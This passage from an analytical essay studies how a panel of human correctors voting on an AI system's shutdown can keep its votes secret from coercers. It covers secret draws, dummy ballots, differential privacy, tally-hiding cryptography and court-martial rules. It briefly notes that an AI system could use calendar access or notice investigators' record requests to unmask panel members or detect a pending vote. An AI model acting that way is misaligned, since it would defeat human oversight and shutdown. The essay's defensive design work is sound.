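A panel could keep the speed of a small group by drawing its members secretly from a large pool. Suppose a government publishes a list of 100 qualified correctors, and a lottery picks five of them for each case without revealing which five. After a 5–0 vote for shutdown, an outsider knows only that five people on the list voted yes. The probability that any particular person on the list did is 5%, compared with 100% for each panel member if the five names were public.

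The draw also makes it harder to target threats at panel members. A coercer who threatened 60 of the 100 people on the list would reach three of the five panel members on average. The other 57 would have no vote to change but could still call the police. A coercer could still threaten to punish all 100 people if the panel orders a shutdown, but few could make that threat credible.

The protection lasts only while the names stay secret. Whoever runs the lottery knows them and becomes a target, unless cryptography or several officials acting together can keep the full list from any one person. Members might also give themselves away by canceling appointments or traveling at short notice. If a coercer used such clues to narrow the list to ten people, the probability that each of them had voted yes in the 5–0 case would rise from 5% to 50%. An AI system with access to the calendars of everyone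 in the pool would be well placed to find these clues. A bribed member could also reveal their own selection and perhaps their colleagues' names.

The results of small random panels also depend partly on luck. If 60 of the 100 people in the pool favored shutdown and 40 opposed it, a random panel of five would have a majority against shutdown about 31% of the time. The losing side would have good reason to ask for another draw.

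Peru's experience with anonymous judges shows how courts may react to hidden decision-makers. In 1992, during the Shining Path insurgency, President Alberto Fujimori's government decreed that "faceless judges" could try people accused of terrorism and treason. Military judges heard the treason cases. The judges sat behind one-way glass and spoke through devices that distorted their voices. Peru ended the practice in 1997.

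That year the UN Human Rights Committee ruled against the system in *Polay Campos v. Peru*. It found that trials by faceless judges guaranteed neither independence nor impartiality, partly because serving members of the armed forces could sit on the tribunals. In *Castillo Petruzzi v. Peru* (1999), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered the cases of four Chileans whom a military tribunal had convicted of treason. The defendants could not know who their judges were, so they could not assess the judges' competence or object to them for bias. The court ordered a new trial and criticized the use of faceless judges again in later Peruvian cases.

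These rulings do not isolate the effect of anonymity, since the trials were also closed to the public and the defense worked under severe restrictions. They also concerned people facing long prison sentences, whereas a shutdown order would mainly cost a company money. But the objection about bias applies to any panel with anonymous members. A developer could not object that a corrector worked for its biggest competitor if it never learned that the corrector had voted.

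Publishing the pool would answer part of this objection. The developer could challenge anyone on the list before an emergency arose, and a judge who knew the names could check the five panel members for new conflicts of interest after the draw. But the developer would have to rely on the judge for anything that had changed since it last saw the list, and the judge would be one more person a coercer could pursue for the names.

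## Padding the count with dummy ballots

A panel of five can publish a count of nine without recruiting anyone if officials add four *dummy ballots*, which no member cast, to hide the real count. Dummies cost almost nothing and, unlike extra members, can't be bribed or threatened. But they protect members only if outsiders can't work out how officials marked them.

Suppose the rules call for two yes dummies and two no dummies. A unanimous vote for shutdown then appears as 7–2, and anyone who has read the rules can subtract two from each side to get 5–0. Keeping the rules secret would not help for long, because outsiders would soon notice that neither side ever got fewer than two votes.

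In Selene, an electronic voting system, each voter has a secret tracking number and can find their vote beside it in a public list. A coerced voter can point to someone else's number, but the coercer may reply that the number is his own. Jamroga and colleagues mention extended versions of Selene that add dummy votes, which people must subtract to get the true result. The dummies give a coerced voter other entries to point to, but they don't hide the tally.

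### Four coin tosses

Suppose instead that officials toss a fair coin for each of the four dummy ballots and keep the results secret. If an outsider also treats the five members' votes as fair coin tosses, all nine ballots are equally likely to be yes votes. Given the published count, the probability that any particular member voted yes is then the share of yes votes in that count.

| Published count | Posterior that a given member voted yes | Possible true tallies | Chance that most members voted yes |
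|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 100% | 5–0 only | 100% |
| 8–1 | 89% | 4–1 or 5–0 | 100% |
| 7–2 | 78% | 3–2 to 5–0 | 100% |
| 6–3 | 67% | 2–3 to 5–0 | 88% |
| 5–4 | 56% | 1–4 to 5–0 | 64% |

A true 5–0 vote is most likely to be published as 7–2, which leaves a 7/9 probability, rather than certainty, that any given member voted yes. But one time in 16, all four dummy ballots come up yes, and the published 9–0 discloses every vote. On a panel whose members are each 90% likely to vote yes, the dummies would cut the share of results that disclose all five votes from 59% to about 4%. Each further dummy would halve that share.

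An outsider who expected a lopsided vote would still learn a good deal. If they gave each member a 90% chance of voting yes, a published 7–2 would make them 72% sure that the vote was unanimous and 94% sure that any given member voted yes.

With this protection, the panel can no longer prove who won a close vote. A published 5–4 result fits any true tally from 1–4 to 5–0. If each member voted by coin toss, the apparent winner of a 5–4 result would have lost the true vote 36% of the time. A true 3–2 vote for shutdown looks like a defeat whenever fewer than two of the dummy ballots are yes votes, which happens 31% of the time.

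Dummies also protect members from a coercer who already knows some of the votes. In the earlier example, a coercer had bribed two members to vote no, so a 3–2 result revealed that the other three had voted yes. If the four dummies split evenly, the panel would publish 5–4. Subtracting the two known no votes leaves 5–2 among the other three members and the four dummies, so the coercer could be only 71% sure that any one of those members had voted yes.

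### How much the padded count leaks

δ is still the probability of the most likely count among the other ballots, which now include the dummies. With four fair-coin dummies, it falls from 0.375 to 0.27 on a panel of five coin-toss voters, and from 0.66 to 0.32 on a panel whose members are each 90% likely to vote yes. Adding four real members of the second kind would reduce δ only to 0.43. A fair coin hides a member's vote better than a predictable colleague does.

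About 60 dummies would bring δ down to 0.1 on either panel, whereas a panel of predictable members would need about 180 people to do the same. But with 60 dummies, the count would show the wrong winner about 45% of the time for a 3–2 vote, and about a quarter of the time even for a 5–0 vote.

These values of δ assume that outsiders see only the padded count. In practice they also see whether the system keeps running, which reveals the true outcome. For coin-toss voters, the outcome alone has a δ of 0.375, so dummies don't reduce the leakage once the outcome is known. For the panel at 90%, δ stays at 0.32, because one member's vote rarely changes the outcome and most of the leakage comes from the count. Dummies therefore help most when a panel usually agrees.

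Dummy ballots protect members less when the panel votes repeatedly. If the members voted the same way at 16 meetings, with fresh dummies each time, an outsider could average the published counts, subtract the two yes dummies expected at each meeting, and recover the true tally about 94% of the time. Officials could prevent this by reusing the same dummies, but then any change in the published count would reflect a change in the members' votes. An outsider could compare the ballots before and after Farid replaced Eve as easily as if there were no dummies.

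### Differential privacy

However many fair-coin dummies officials add, the published count could still disclose every vote. *Differential privacy*, a standard that statisticians use when they publish data about people, rules this out. As Kuriwaki and colleagues define it, adding or removing one person's record may change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.72 and the designer chooses ε (epsilon). Smaller values of ε give more privacy.

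On a panel where everyone must vote, the natural comparison is between a yes and a no from the same member. For every possible published result, and whatever the other members did,

P(result | the member voted yes) ≤ e^ε × P(result | the member voted no)

and the same must hold with yes and no exchanged.

A panel can meet this standard by adding a random whole number Z, positive or negative, to the number of yes votes and adjusting the number of no votes so that the total stays at five. A suitable choice is *two-sided geometric noise*, in which each step away from zero is less likely than the last by the same factor:

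P(Z = z) = (1 − a)/(1 + a) × a^|z|, where a = e^−ε

At ε = 1, the count stays the same 46% of the time, rises by one 17% of the time and falls by one 17% of the time, with larger changes rarer. The noise can produce impossible results, such as 6 yes votes from five people, but the panel can round those to 5–0 without weakening the guarantee. A published 5–0 no longer proves that the vote was unanimous, since a 4–1 or even a 3–2 vote could have produced it.

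If the true vote is 3–2, the published count shows the wrong winner whenever Z is negative, which happens about 27% of the time at ε = 1. The table compares that risk with the privacy members gain.

| ε | Highest possible posterior, from a 50% prior | Chance that a 3–2 vote shows the wrong winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |

The limit on the posterior holds even against a coercer who knows the other four votes. The two percentages in each row add up to 100% because, when the other four members split 2–2, the winner is whatever the fifth member chose. Making the panel more likely to show the right winner therefore also makes it more likely to expose that member's vote to someone who knows about the split.

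Kuriwaki and colleagues make the same point about public elections. If one vote decides an election and officials announce the true winner, removing that vote changes the announcement, which differential privacy doesn't allow at any value of ε. At very small values of ε, the closest elections would in effect become lotteries. They conclude that differential privacy seems incompatible with the integrity of a single vote.

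A shutdown panel could act on its true count and publish only the noisy one. The noise would then not affect whether a system stays on, but the panel's action would reveal the true outcome and break the guarantee for a member whose vote was decisive. The guarantee also weakens with each ballot, because the values of ε add up. Two ballots on the same question at ε = 1 can reveal as much about a member who votes the same way both times as one ballot at ε = 2, which allows a posterior of 88%.

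### Noise in North Carolina's election results

The North Carolina General Assembly's *Voting data maintained by precinct* requires counties to report votes by the precinct where each voter lives, including votes cast early or by mail, without compromising ballot secrecy. According to the State Board of Elections' *Historical Election Results Data*, the board adds statistical noise to these published results so that nobody can combine them with other records to find out how a person voted, and it warns against using them as a source of official results.

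Kuriwaki and colleagues call this policy a poor fit for elections. Noise usually preserves the overall patterns in a large dataset, but researchers can draw valid conclusions only if they know how the noise was generated, and North Carolina had not published its method. The noisy files may also show a win for a candidate who lost the certified count. Newer methods could keep a constituency's totals exact while adding noise to the counts for smaller units within it, but they are complex, and no election office had adopted them when the study came out in 2025. As with redaction, officials still see the true votes.

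A voter in North Carolina who doubts the noisy figures can at least look up the certified ones. A shutdown panel can't publish a larger exact total alongside its noisy count, because the noise has to hide the votes of its entire electorate.

A low-turnout runoff in North Carolina in May 2024 is closer to what a small panel would face. The North Carolina State Board of Elections' *To Protect the Secrecy of the Ballot in Second Primary* (2024) explains that so few people had voted that everyone at a given voting site might have chosen the same candidate. The board removed the precinct details from its website but left up the county and statewide results. It has not released the noisy precinct files for that election either.

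### Decoy ballots

Designers of electronic voting systems also use fake ballots that officials throw away before counting, so the tally stays exact. These ballots are meant to let people pretend they sold their votes or obeyed a threat.

In random-sample voting, a lottery picks perhaps a thousand voters to decide a question for a whole population. In Chaum's *Random-Sample Voting* (2022), these voters receive ballots by mail and vote online. Any eligible voter can ask for a *decoy ballot*, which works the same way but never counts. The requester receives separate proof that it is a decoy, but a vote buyer cannot tell. Chaum expects people to sell their decoys, and wants officials to supply enough of them to keep prices too low to tempt the real voters. *Thwarting Vote Buying Through Decoy Ballots* analyzes this market and argues that decoys can use up a buyer's budget, since their holders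 can profit from selling them while protecting the election. Chaum (2025) reports that the Council of Europe has used the technology, including decoys, in a binding election.

Decoys could help a panel whose members come from a secret draw. If five correctors came from a public pool of 100, the other 95 could receive decoys and clear their calendars for the same day. A coercer watching for canceled appointments would then see all 100 people cancel. But the five would probably want to study the evidence and question experts together, so the decoy holders would have to hold convincing meetings of their own.

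The panel would also need to change how Chaum's system proves that the draw was fair. In the basic version, officials publish the real voters' names once voting has closed, which would reveal all five votes if the result were 5–0. In Chaum's alternative, randomly chosen verifiers each learn one voter's identity, and only the verifiers' names become public. But a coercer who wanted the five correctors' names would know which five verifiers to ask.

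### Fake credentials

In 2005, the cryptographers Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson proposed a scheme that lets voters deceive a coercer who demands their login details. Each voter has a secret *credential*, a kind of password that makes a ballot valid, and can invent a fake one that looks the same. A coerced voter hands over the fake, or uses it to vote as instructed while the coercer watches, and later votes freely with the real one. Officials remove the ballots with fake credentials before the count and prove that they did so correctly. *TRIP* (2022) points out that credentials last for many elections, so a coercer who has accepted a fake may make fewer demands later.

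Removing ballots cast with fake credentials can still reveal that someone used one. Spycher, Koenig and colleagues, in *Achieving Meaningful Efficiency in Coercion-Resistant, Verifiable Internet Voting*, noted that outsiders can see the number of ballots cast and the number counted. A coercer can promise to pay a voter if the difference is below some number, or threaten to damage the voter's car if it is above. Using a fake credential adds one to the difference, so the voter has a reason to obey. The threat works best when few people use fake credentials, as is likely when a system is new.

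If the five correctors on a panel cast six ballots and officials discard one, a coercer who threatened a single member has good reason to think that member cheated.

Cortier, Gaudry and Yang (2024), in *Is the JCJ voting system really coercion-resistant?*, found a further leak in the 2005 scheme and in the systems that follow its structure. Voters may vote again if they change their minds, and the removal stage shows how many ballots were repeats. In their deliberately extreme example, supporters of candidate A always vote once and supporters of B always vote twice, so the number of repeats equals the number of honest votes for B. If a coercer tells Alice to vote for A and she secretly casts one ballot for B, the count for B exceeds the number of repeats by one, and the coercer knows that she disobeyed. She could vote twice to fit the pattern, but a similar attack then works against voters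 ordered to support B.

Their replacement, CHide, marks each ballot as valid or invalid while it is still encrypted, then shuffles the ballots before revealing the marks. Outsiders see the total number of ballots and the number of invalid ones, but can't tell repeats from fakes. They can still see the difference between ballots cast and ballots counted, which Spycher and colleagues had worried about. Election authorities can mask that difference by adding a random number of fake ballots of their own.

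In a large election, officials have to limit these extra ballots because of the computing they require. According to Keeler and Smyth, the work grows with the square of the number of ballots in Civitas, the best-known implementation of the 2005 scheme, but only in proportion to the number in Athena, a newer system they describe. On a panel, if officials added between zero and nine fakes, with each number equally likely, one more fake from a coerced corrector would be hard to spot, with a δ of only 0.1 for the number of discarded ballots. The computing would be minor, since comparing every pair among 15 ballots takes 105 comparisons.

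None of this would protect a disobedient corrector after a 5–0 tally.

### Null ballots

Some systems add *null ballots*, which change nobody's vote, to hide who took part. In KTV-Helios, a variant of the internet voting system Helios, other people and an automated server can post an encrypted zero next to any voter's name. The system adds up the encrypted entries beside each name, so the zeros don't change the total. An outsider who sees three entries beside Alice's name can't tell whether she cast any of them.

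Loki, a system from 2024, has a server add "noise ballots" to each voter's public record. Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias (2026), in *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion*, found that Loki's noise settings let a coercer detect whether a voter had obeyed an order not to vote. The number and timing of the noise ballots have to mask what real voters do, which a designer can only estimate in advance.

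Null ballots are not useful on a panel of five whose members must all vote. They would be more useful on a panel of 65 that acts with a quorum and must keep its attendance list secret.

### Who adds the dummies and who knows the true count

If one official tosses the coins for a padded count, that official can subtract the dummies to find the real count, which makes them an obvious person to threaten. The official could also cheat by choosing the dummies to make a narrow vote look like a landslide or a defeat.

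With paper ballots, an official could draw four sealed dummies from a drum containing equal numbers of yes and no votes and drop them unopened into the ballot box. Nobody would know how the dummies had split, so the winner of a close vote would be uncertain. To be sure of the result, someone would have to count the five real ballots first, and that person would know the true tally.

Electronic systems can divide the job so that no single person knows all the dummy votes. In *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022), several servers each add their own fair-coin noise to an encrypted count. All but one of the servers may be colluding, and those servers could subtract their own noise or never add any, so each server has to add enough noise to protect people on its own. If three officials each added four dummies to a panel's count, any two could collude and the remaining four dummies would still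 hide the members' votes. But with all 12 dummies included, the count would show the wrong winner of a 3–2 vote about 39% of the time, up from 31% with four.

The officials also need to prove, without revealing the results, that they tossed their coins fairly. An official can publish each toss in encrypted form, and a public source of randomness then determines whether to reverse it. The official can't control the final result, and outsiders can't see it. *VDDP* (2025), which credits Biswas and Cormode with the verifiable fair-coin method, extends such proofs to other kinds of noise and tries to make them more efficient.

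None of this proves that the panel reached the outcome it announced, because a padded 5–4 could result from a win by either side. The panel would need a separate proof that at least three of the real ballots were yes votes, which cryptography can provide without revealing the tally. With that proof, the padded count would only give the public a rough idea of how divided the members were, and only if people trust figures that officials have deliberately altered. On a panel whose members are each 90% likely to vote yes, publishing the padded count alongside the outcome raises δ from 0.05 to 0.32.

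## Publishing only the outcome

A panel that can prove its outcome doesn't need to publish a count, padded or exact. It can announce that it has shut the system down and keep the number of votes on each side secret.

To see how much this helps, take one corrector on a panel of five where three yes votes shut the system down. As before, X is the number of yes votes among the other four. If the corrector votes yes, the system shuts down when X is at least 2. If the corrector votes no, it shuts down only when X is at least 3. An observer who sees nothing but the outcome can do no better than to decide "yes" after a shutdown, so

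δ = P(X ≥ 2) − P(X ≥ 3) = P(X = 2)

This is the chance that the other four members split 2–2, which makes the corrector's vote decisive. For other panels, where a shutdown takes t yes votes, the same subtraction gives δ = P(X = t − 1).

With a published tally, δ is the probability of the most likely count among the other members. Hiding the tally therefore reduces δ only if an exact split at the threshold is not the most likely count. When the other four vote by coin toss, 2–2 is the most likely count, and δ is 0.375 whether or not the panel publishes the tally. When each is 90% likely to vote yes, the most likely count is 4–0, with a probability of 0.66, and a 2–2 split has a probability of 0.05, so hiding the tally reduces δ from 0.66 to 0.05.

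The table compares the two publication rules for panels that decide by majority.

| Panel size | Colleagues 50% likely to vote yes: tally or outcome | 70% likely: tally | 70% likely: outcome | 90% likely: tally | 90% likely: outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.005 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.0002 |

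Hiding the tally helps most when votes are lopsided, which is also when a published tally would often be unanimous. To bring δ down to 0.05, the panel at 90% would need about 710 members if it published its tally, but five if it published only the outcome.

*Ordinos* (Küsters, Liedtke and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern, using a formula for any number of candidates. In an example where voters choose among three candidates with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, publishing the full counts leaks the most, publishing the ranking leaks less, and publishing only the winner leaks the least. If voters are equally likely to choose any candidate, the ranking leaks as much as the counts, because an observer's best guess between two candidates is whichever came out ahead.

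### Panels that gain little

A surprising outcome can reveal a lot even when δ is low. On the five-member panel at 90%, a shutdown raises the probability that a given member voted yes only from 90% to 90.4%. But if the panel announces that the system will keep running, the probability that the member voted no rises from 10% to 61%. This outcome occurs in fewer than 1% of votes, so it adds little to δ, but the disclosure could still matter a great deal to a member whose employer had been counting on a shutdown.

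Hiding the tally also gives no added protection to the earlier panel of a regulator's member, an academic and a developer's member. The academic's vote usually decides the outcome, so the academic's δ stays at 0.82, while δ for the other two members stays at 0.5.

δ also depends on the number of votes needed for a shutdown. If each colleague on a panel of five is 90% likely to vote yes, raising the requirement from three votes to four increases δ from 0.05 to 0.29. If all five must agree, δ is 0.66, the same as with a published tally. A higher requirement is closer to the number of yes votes everyone expects, so a single vote decides the outcome more often.

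These figures assume that members vote independently. In the earlier mix of clear and ambiguous cases, hiding the tally lowers δ only from 0.56 to 0.47 for an outsider watching a member who votes on the evidence. For a coercer who can't tell clear cases from ambiguous ones and wants to know whether a threat worked, δ falls from 0.36 to 0.21.

### When a missing margin gives the vote away

A panel might publish its margins except when the vote is unanimous. If it then announces a shutdown without giving a margin, anyone who knows the rule can tell that the vote was 5–0, and the members are as exposed as if the panel had published the margin.

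Widening the exception helps only partly. If the panel published 3–2 results and withheld anything more lopsided, a shutdown announced without a margin could be 4–1 or 5–0. On the panel at 90%, an outsider would be 93% sure that any given member voted yes. This rule has a δ of 0.29, less than half the δ for publishing every tally but about six times the δ for publishing only outcomes.

Letting the chair decide whether to disclose the margin doesn't solve the problem. If a chair disclosed half of all split votes at random and never disclosed a unanimous one, outsiders who saw a shutdown announced without a margin would raise their estimate of the probability that the vote was unanimous from 60% to 75%. Gossip can have the same effect. If word usually gets out when a panel is divided, outsiders will take the absence of rumors as a sign that the panel was unanimous.

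A panel can safely withhold a margin for reasons that outsiders already know, such as the number of voters. *Kite* (2025), a system that lets people delegate their votes privately, normally publishes each option's percentage of the vote. When only a few delegates take part, the paper suggests revealing just the winning option. Since the number of delegates doesn't depend on how they vote, the decision to withhold the percentages reveals nothing about their votes. For a small shutdown panel, the equivalent rule is never to publish a margin.

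### Keeping a failed motion quiet

Users will notice a shutdown, but a panel that doesn't publicize its meetings doesn't have to disclose that a shutdown motion failed.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that such a panel will vote in a given week, and treats each member's vote as a coin toss. If the system is still running at the end of the week, the chance that a vote took place falls to 11%, and the chance that a particular member voted against shutdown is about 8%. If the panel had announced a failed motion, the chance that this member voted against shutdown would be 69%.

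Not publishing failed shutdown votes protects members on both sides. A hostile state that wanted the system switched off would not know whether anyone had refused to do it, and a developer that would have punished the two members who voted for shutdown in a 2–3 vote would not know that anyone had proposed it.

This protection is easily lost, however. A panel that always votes on the first Monday of the month reveals a failed motion by leaving the system on. Staff who prepare the evidence may talk, and an AI system may notice when investigators start requesting its records. The panel also has to keep every failed motion secret. If it announced only the motions that failed unanimously, to reassure the public that the system was safe, it would reveal how all five members voted.

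### Counting votes that nobody sees

Someone still has to work out which side won. A teller can count paper ballots in private and announce only the outcome, but the teller then knows the tally, and everyone else has to trust the teller.

Many organizations, including the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics and the German Research Foundation, count their votes in full but publish only the result (Huber, Küsters and colleagues, *Kryvos*, 2022). Civica Election Services, a large provider of electronic voting, told Huber and colleagues that it runs several dozen such elections a year. Some clients want to avoid revealing that a winner has a weak mandate. In all these elections, neither voters nor outside observers can check that the announced result is correct.

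Tally-hiding systems let people check the published outcome, and some early designs were for small groups. *Electronic Jury Voting Protocols* (Hevia and Kiwi, 2003) describes a way for a jury to reveal only whether its count has reached a set number. Ting and Hung (2004), in *A Small-Scale Voting Protocol Hiding Vote-Counts of All Candidates*, intended their protocol for company boards and parliamentary committees. According to Küsters and colleagues, who developed it, Ordinos was the first tally-hiding system with both a security proof and a way for outsiders to check the whole process.

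If a panel used Ordinos, each member's device would encrypt the vote and post it on a public list, together with a proof that it contained one valid vote. The encryption lets anyone add the votes into an encrypted count without reading them. Several trustees each hold part of the key. Together, they compare the encrypted count with the threshold and decrypt only whether at least three members voted yes, so no trustee learns the tally. They also publish a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that they did the comparison correctly and reveals nothing else.

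The trustees could still misuse the key. The designers choose how many trustees are needed to decrypt, and if that many collude, they can read each ballot separately. The correctors might serve as their own trustees to avoid bringing in outsiders. But if any three of the five could decrypt, three colleagues could secretly read the other two members' votes. If all five were needed, one member who opposed a shutdown could block it by refusing to take part.

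Ordinos is fast enough for a shutdown panel. Its running time depends mainly on the number of candidates and hardly at all on the number of voters. A yes-or-no vote requires only one comparison of two encrypted numbers, which took 8.5 to 10.5 seconds on the researchers' computers.

Küsters and colleagues prove that hiding the tally doesn't make cheating easier in their system. The risk of getting caught depends on how often voters check that their devices encrypted their votes correctly and that their ballots appear on the public list. If voters make each check only half the time, someone who changes one vote could go unnoticed half the time, however much of the result officials publish. A panel of five can require every member to make both checks.

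### Who learns the tally in Kryvos

Kryvos makes a different compromise. Its officials, called talliers, learn the full tally, but the public learns only the outcome and can verify it.

Each voter splits their vote into random-looking numbers, one for each tallier. For example, three talliers might receive 37, 85 and 81 for a yes vote, which counts as 1. These add up to 203, and the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101, which is 1. Someone who sees only one or two of the numbers learns nothing about the vote. The voter also publishes a sealed version of each number, called a *commitment*. Nobody can read or change the sealed number, but anyone can add commitments together.

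Each tallier adds up the numbers it received from all the voters. The talliers then combine their totals to get the tally, and one of them produces a proof that the announced outcome matches the published commitments. Checking the proof takes about 15 milliseconds.

Huber and colleagues describe the result as two levels of privacy. The public learns only the outcome if every tallier is honest, and the talliers learn only the tally as long as at least one of them is honest. After a 5–0 vote on a shutdown panel, each tallier therefore knows how every member voted, and a coercer could find out from any one of them.

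In return, Kryvos is much faster than Ordinos with complicated ballots, such as those where voters rank several candidates. A panel voting on one yes-or-no question has little use for that speed, so it should prefer a system like Ordinos, in which nobody learns the tally.

*Towards Secure Virtual Elections* (Tassa and Dery, 2024) describes a method that also hides the tally from the talliers, using simpler cryptography than Ordinos. The talliers work out the winner from pieces of the ballots without reassembling any ballot. With five talliers, it would take three to reassemble a ballot. However, the method relies on the talliers to follow the procedure, whereas Ordinos produces a proof that outsiders can check.

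Hiding the tally doesn't help if a member can prove how they voted. *Audit-or-Cast* (2026), which cites Ordinos as one of several practical verifiable systems, warns that such systems often rely on trusted devices or let voters keep receipts they can show to someone else. A corrector who recorded the random numbers a device used to encrypt their vote could give them to a coercer as proof. Panel members would therefore need to vote on equipment they could not alter or copy data from, preferably in a supervised room.

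### The balancing attack

Hiding the tally protects a corrector when their vote is unlikely to decide the outcome. A coercer who controls other members can make that vote more likely to be decisive. Küsters and colleagues call this the *balancing attack*.

In their example, ten honest voters are each 90% likely to choose the first of two candidates. The attacker orders eight controlled voters to choose the second. Each candidate can then expect nine votes, so one further vote will often decide the winner. If the attacker is watching an eleventh honest voter, the eight controlled votes raise δ from about 0.0015 to 0.39, the same value as if officials published the full tally.

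The attack is much easier on a panel of five. In the next table, each honest member is 90% likely to vote for shutdown, and the members the coercer controls vote against it.

| Members the coercer controls | δ if the panel publishes its tally | δ if it publishes only the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| One | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Two | 0.81 | 0.81 |

If the coercer controls two members, hiding the tally is useless, because a shutdown alone proves that all three honest members voted for it.

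This coercer gives up nothing by using the attack, because the controlled members vote the way the coercer wants anyway. The attack would not work for a coercer who wanted the shutdown. If the two controlled members voted yes, at least one of the remaining members would almost certainly cast the third yes vote, and δ for any one of them would fall to 0.01.

Küsters and colleagues consider the attack impractical in big elections, where an attacker usually controls only a small share of the voters. In another of their examples, 100 honest voters each have a 60% chance of choosing one candidate and a 10% chance of choosing the other, and otherwise abstain. An attacker would need about 50 controlled voters to close the expected gap. On a panel of 15 whose members are each 90% likely to vote yes, a coercer would need to control about six. Adding members to a panel that hides its tally therefore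 makes this attack harder.

### Opening only some of the ballots

Officials can also keep part of the tally secret by not counting every ballot. In the *risk-limiting tally* that Jamroga and colleagues propose, officials shuffle the encrypted ballots and open them one at a time, running a statistical test after each. They stop once the risk of naming the wrong winner falls below a limit chosen in advance. The remaining ballots stay sealed, so a voter who disobeyed a coercer can claim that the ballot the coercer demanded is among them.

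The more lopsided the vote, the sooner officials can stop opening ballots, so the method hides the most when voters would otherwise be most exposed. In a close race, officials might have to open nearly all the ballots, so Jamroga and colleagues suggest switching to a method that computes only the winner.

With two options, the test needs at least five opened ballots to bring the risk down to 10%, and nine to bring it down to 1%, even if every opened ballot agrees. These figures assume a pile so large that removing a few ballots hardly changes it. They don't suit a panel of five, where opening five ballots reveals the entire tally. Such a panel also shouldn't accept a 10% risk of announcing the wrong decision when three matching ballots would establish the result with certainty. The method would make more sense for a panel of 65. If its members voted unanimously, officials could stop after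 about 13 ballots with a 0.1% risk of error.

Some people object that leaving votes uncounted is undemocratic. Jamroga and colleagues reply that every ballot has the same chance of being opened. Ryan, Roenne and colleagues acknowledge in a follow-up, *Who was that masked voter?* (2021), that the objection still troubles people. They add that the method does less to stop vote buying than to stop threats, because a voter who wants to be paid may cast the requested ballot in the hope that officials will open it. They propose opening part of every ballot instead, which works when a ballot has many entries but not when it contains a single yes or no.

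### Stopping at three matching votes

A panel of five can use a simpler version with no risk of error. Someone shuffles the five paper ballots and opens them one by one until three agree, which is a majority whatever the unopened ballots contain.

If the first three ballots are all yes votes, the other two stay sealed. An outsider who treats the members' votes as coin tosses expects one of those two to be a yes. That makes four expected yes votes among five members, so the posterior probability that any given member voted yes is 80%. The next table gives the posteriors for the other ways the count can end in a shutdown.

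| Ballots opened | Votes seen | Posterior for each member, if votes are otherwise coin tosses | Posterior, if each member was 90% likely to vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 yes | 80% | 96% |
| 4 | 3 yes, 1 no | 70% | 78% |
| 5 | 3 yes, 2 no | 60% | 60% |

No result proves how any particular member voted, even when all five voted yes. If a coercer ordered a corrector to vote no, the corrector can always say that their ballot was one of the two nobody opened. A lone dissenter also learns less than they would from a 4–1 tally. If the first three ballots are yes votes, the dissenter knows that one of the two sealed ballots is their own but can't tell what is in the other.

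An outsider can still make a good guess. On the panel where each member has a 90% chance of voting yes, the count would stop after three straight yes votes 73% of the time, and the vote would then have an 81% chance of being unanimous. Stopping the count early gives a δ of 0.49 on that panel, compared with 0.66 for publishing the tally and 0.05 for publishing only the outcome. For coin-toss voters, δ is 0.375 under all three methods.

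A coercer who needs certainty would not act on 96%, but one who acts on suspicion might. The method's main advantage over a tally-hiding system is that everyone in the room can follow it without understanding cryptography or trusting a teller. It works only if nobody can recognize a ballot by its fold or handwriting. Someone also has to destroy the sealed ballots in front of witnesses, because anyone who opened them later would learn the full tally.

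## How courts-martial, juries and other courts keep a unanimous vote from being known

American courts-martial normally publish only the outcome, without using cryptography. A panel of service members votes by secret paper ballot, and the court announces whether the panel found the defendant guilty. Panel members resemble correctors more closely than civilian jurors do, because after the trial they go back to serving under superiors who may care about the verdict.

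### How a court-martial votes

A general court-martial normally has eight members, unless the defendant could face the death penalty. Under the Department of Defense's *Rules for Courts-Martial*, the members must discuss the case freely in a closed session and then vote on each charge by secret written ballot. Everyone present must vote, and nobody may use rank to control another member's judgment. A conviction takes three-fourths of the votes, or six out of eight. Anything less is an acquittal, so the panel can't deadlock.

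An outsider who hears of a conviction therefore knows that the vote was 6–2, 7–1 or 8–0. An acquittal reveals less, because as many as five members may have voted guilty. If the outsider treats the votes as coin tosses, a conviction raises the probability that a given member voted guilty from 50% to 78%, while an acquittal lowers it to 45%.

The secret ballot protects members less from each other than from outsiders. Under Article 51 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, as printed in FindLaw's *10 U.S.C. § 851* (2024), the most junior member counts the votes. The panel's president, its highest-ranking member, checks the count and announces the result to the others. After an 8–0 vote, the president knows how every lower-ranking member voted. A shutdown panel that copied the secret ballot would do better to keep its chair away from the count, or use a system in which nobody learns the tally.

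### What Anderson asked for

In 2020 Master Sergeant Anthony Anderson of the US Air Force went on trial for attempted sexual abuse of a child. His lawyers asked the judge to require a unanimous vote for any conviction. If the judge refused, they wanted the panel's president to announce whether a guilty finding was unanimous, "without stating any number or names". The judge denied both requests. The panel found Anderson guilty, and the court did not reveal whether all eight members had agreed.

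Lawyers for another defendant, First Lieutenant Travis Baker, repeated the second request in their *Defense Motion for Unanimous Verdict* (2023) to the U.S. Air Force Trial Judiciary, and argued that such an announcement would not reveal any member's vote. That is true only when the vote is split. If the president announces that the panel was unanimous, anyone who knows the members' names knows that each voted guilty.

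The next table compares the possible rules for an eight-member panel, assuming that each member independently has a 90% chance of voting guilty.

| What the court announces | Posterior that a given member voted guilty, after a conviction | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Only the verdict | 91% | 0.12 |
| The verdict and whether a conviction was unanimous | 100% if unanimous, 84% if not | 0.48 |
| The full tally | 100% after 8–0, 88% after 7–1, 75% after 6–2 | 0.48 |
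| Only the verdict, if a conviction requires all eight votes | 100% | 0.48 |

Granting either of Anderson's requests would have quadrupled the leakage on such a panel. By this measure, announcing whether the vote was unanimous reveals as much as publishing the tally. An observer trying to tell whether a member voted guilty does best by answering "yes" only after an 8–0 result, so knowing the exact split in other cases doesn't help.

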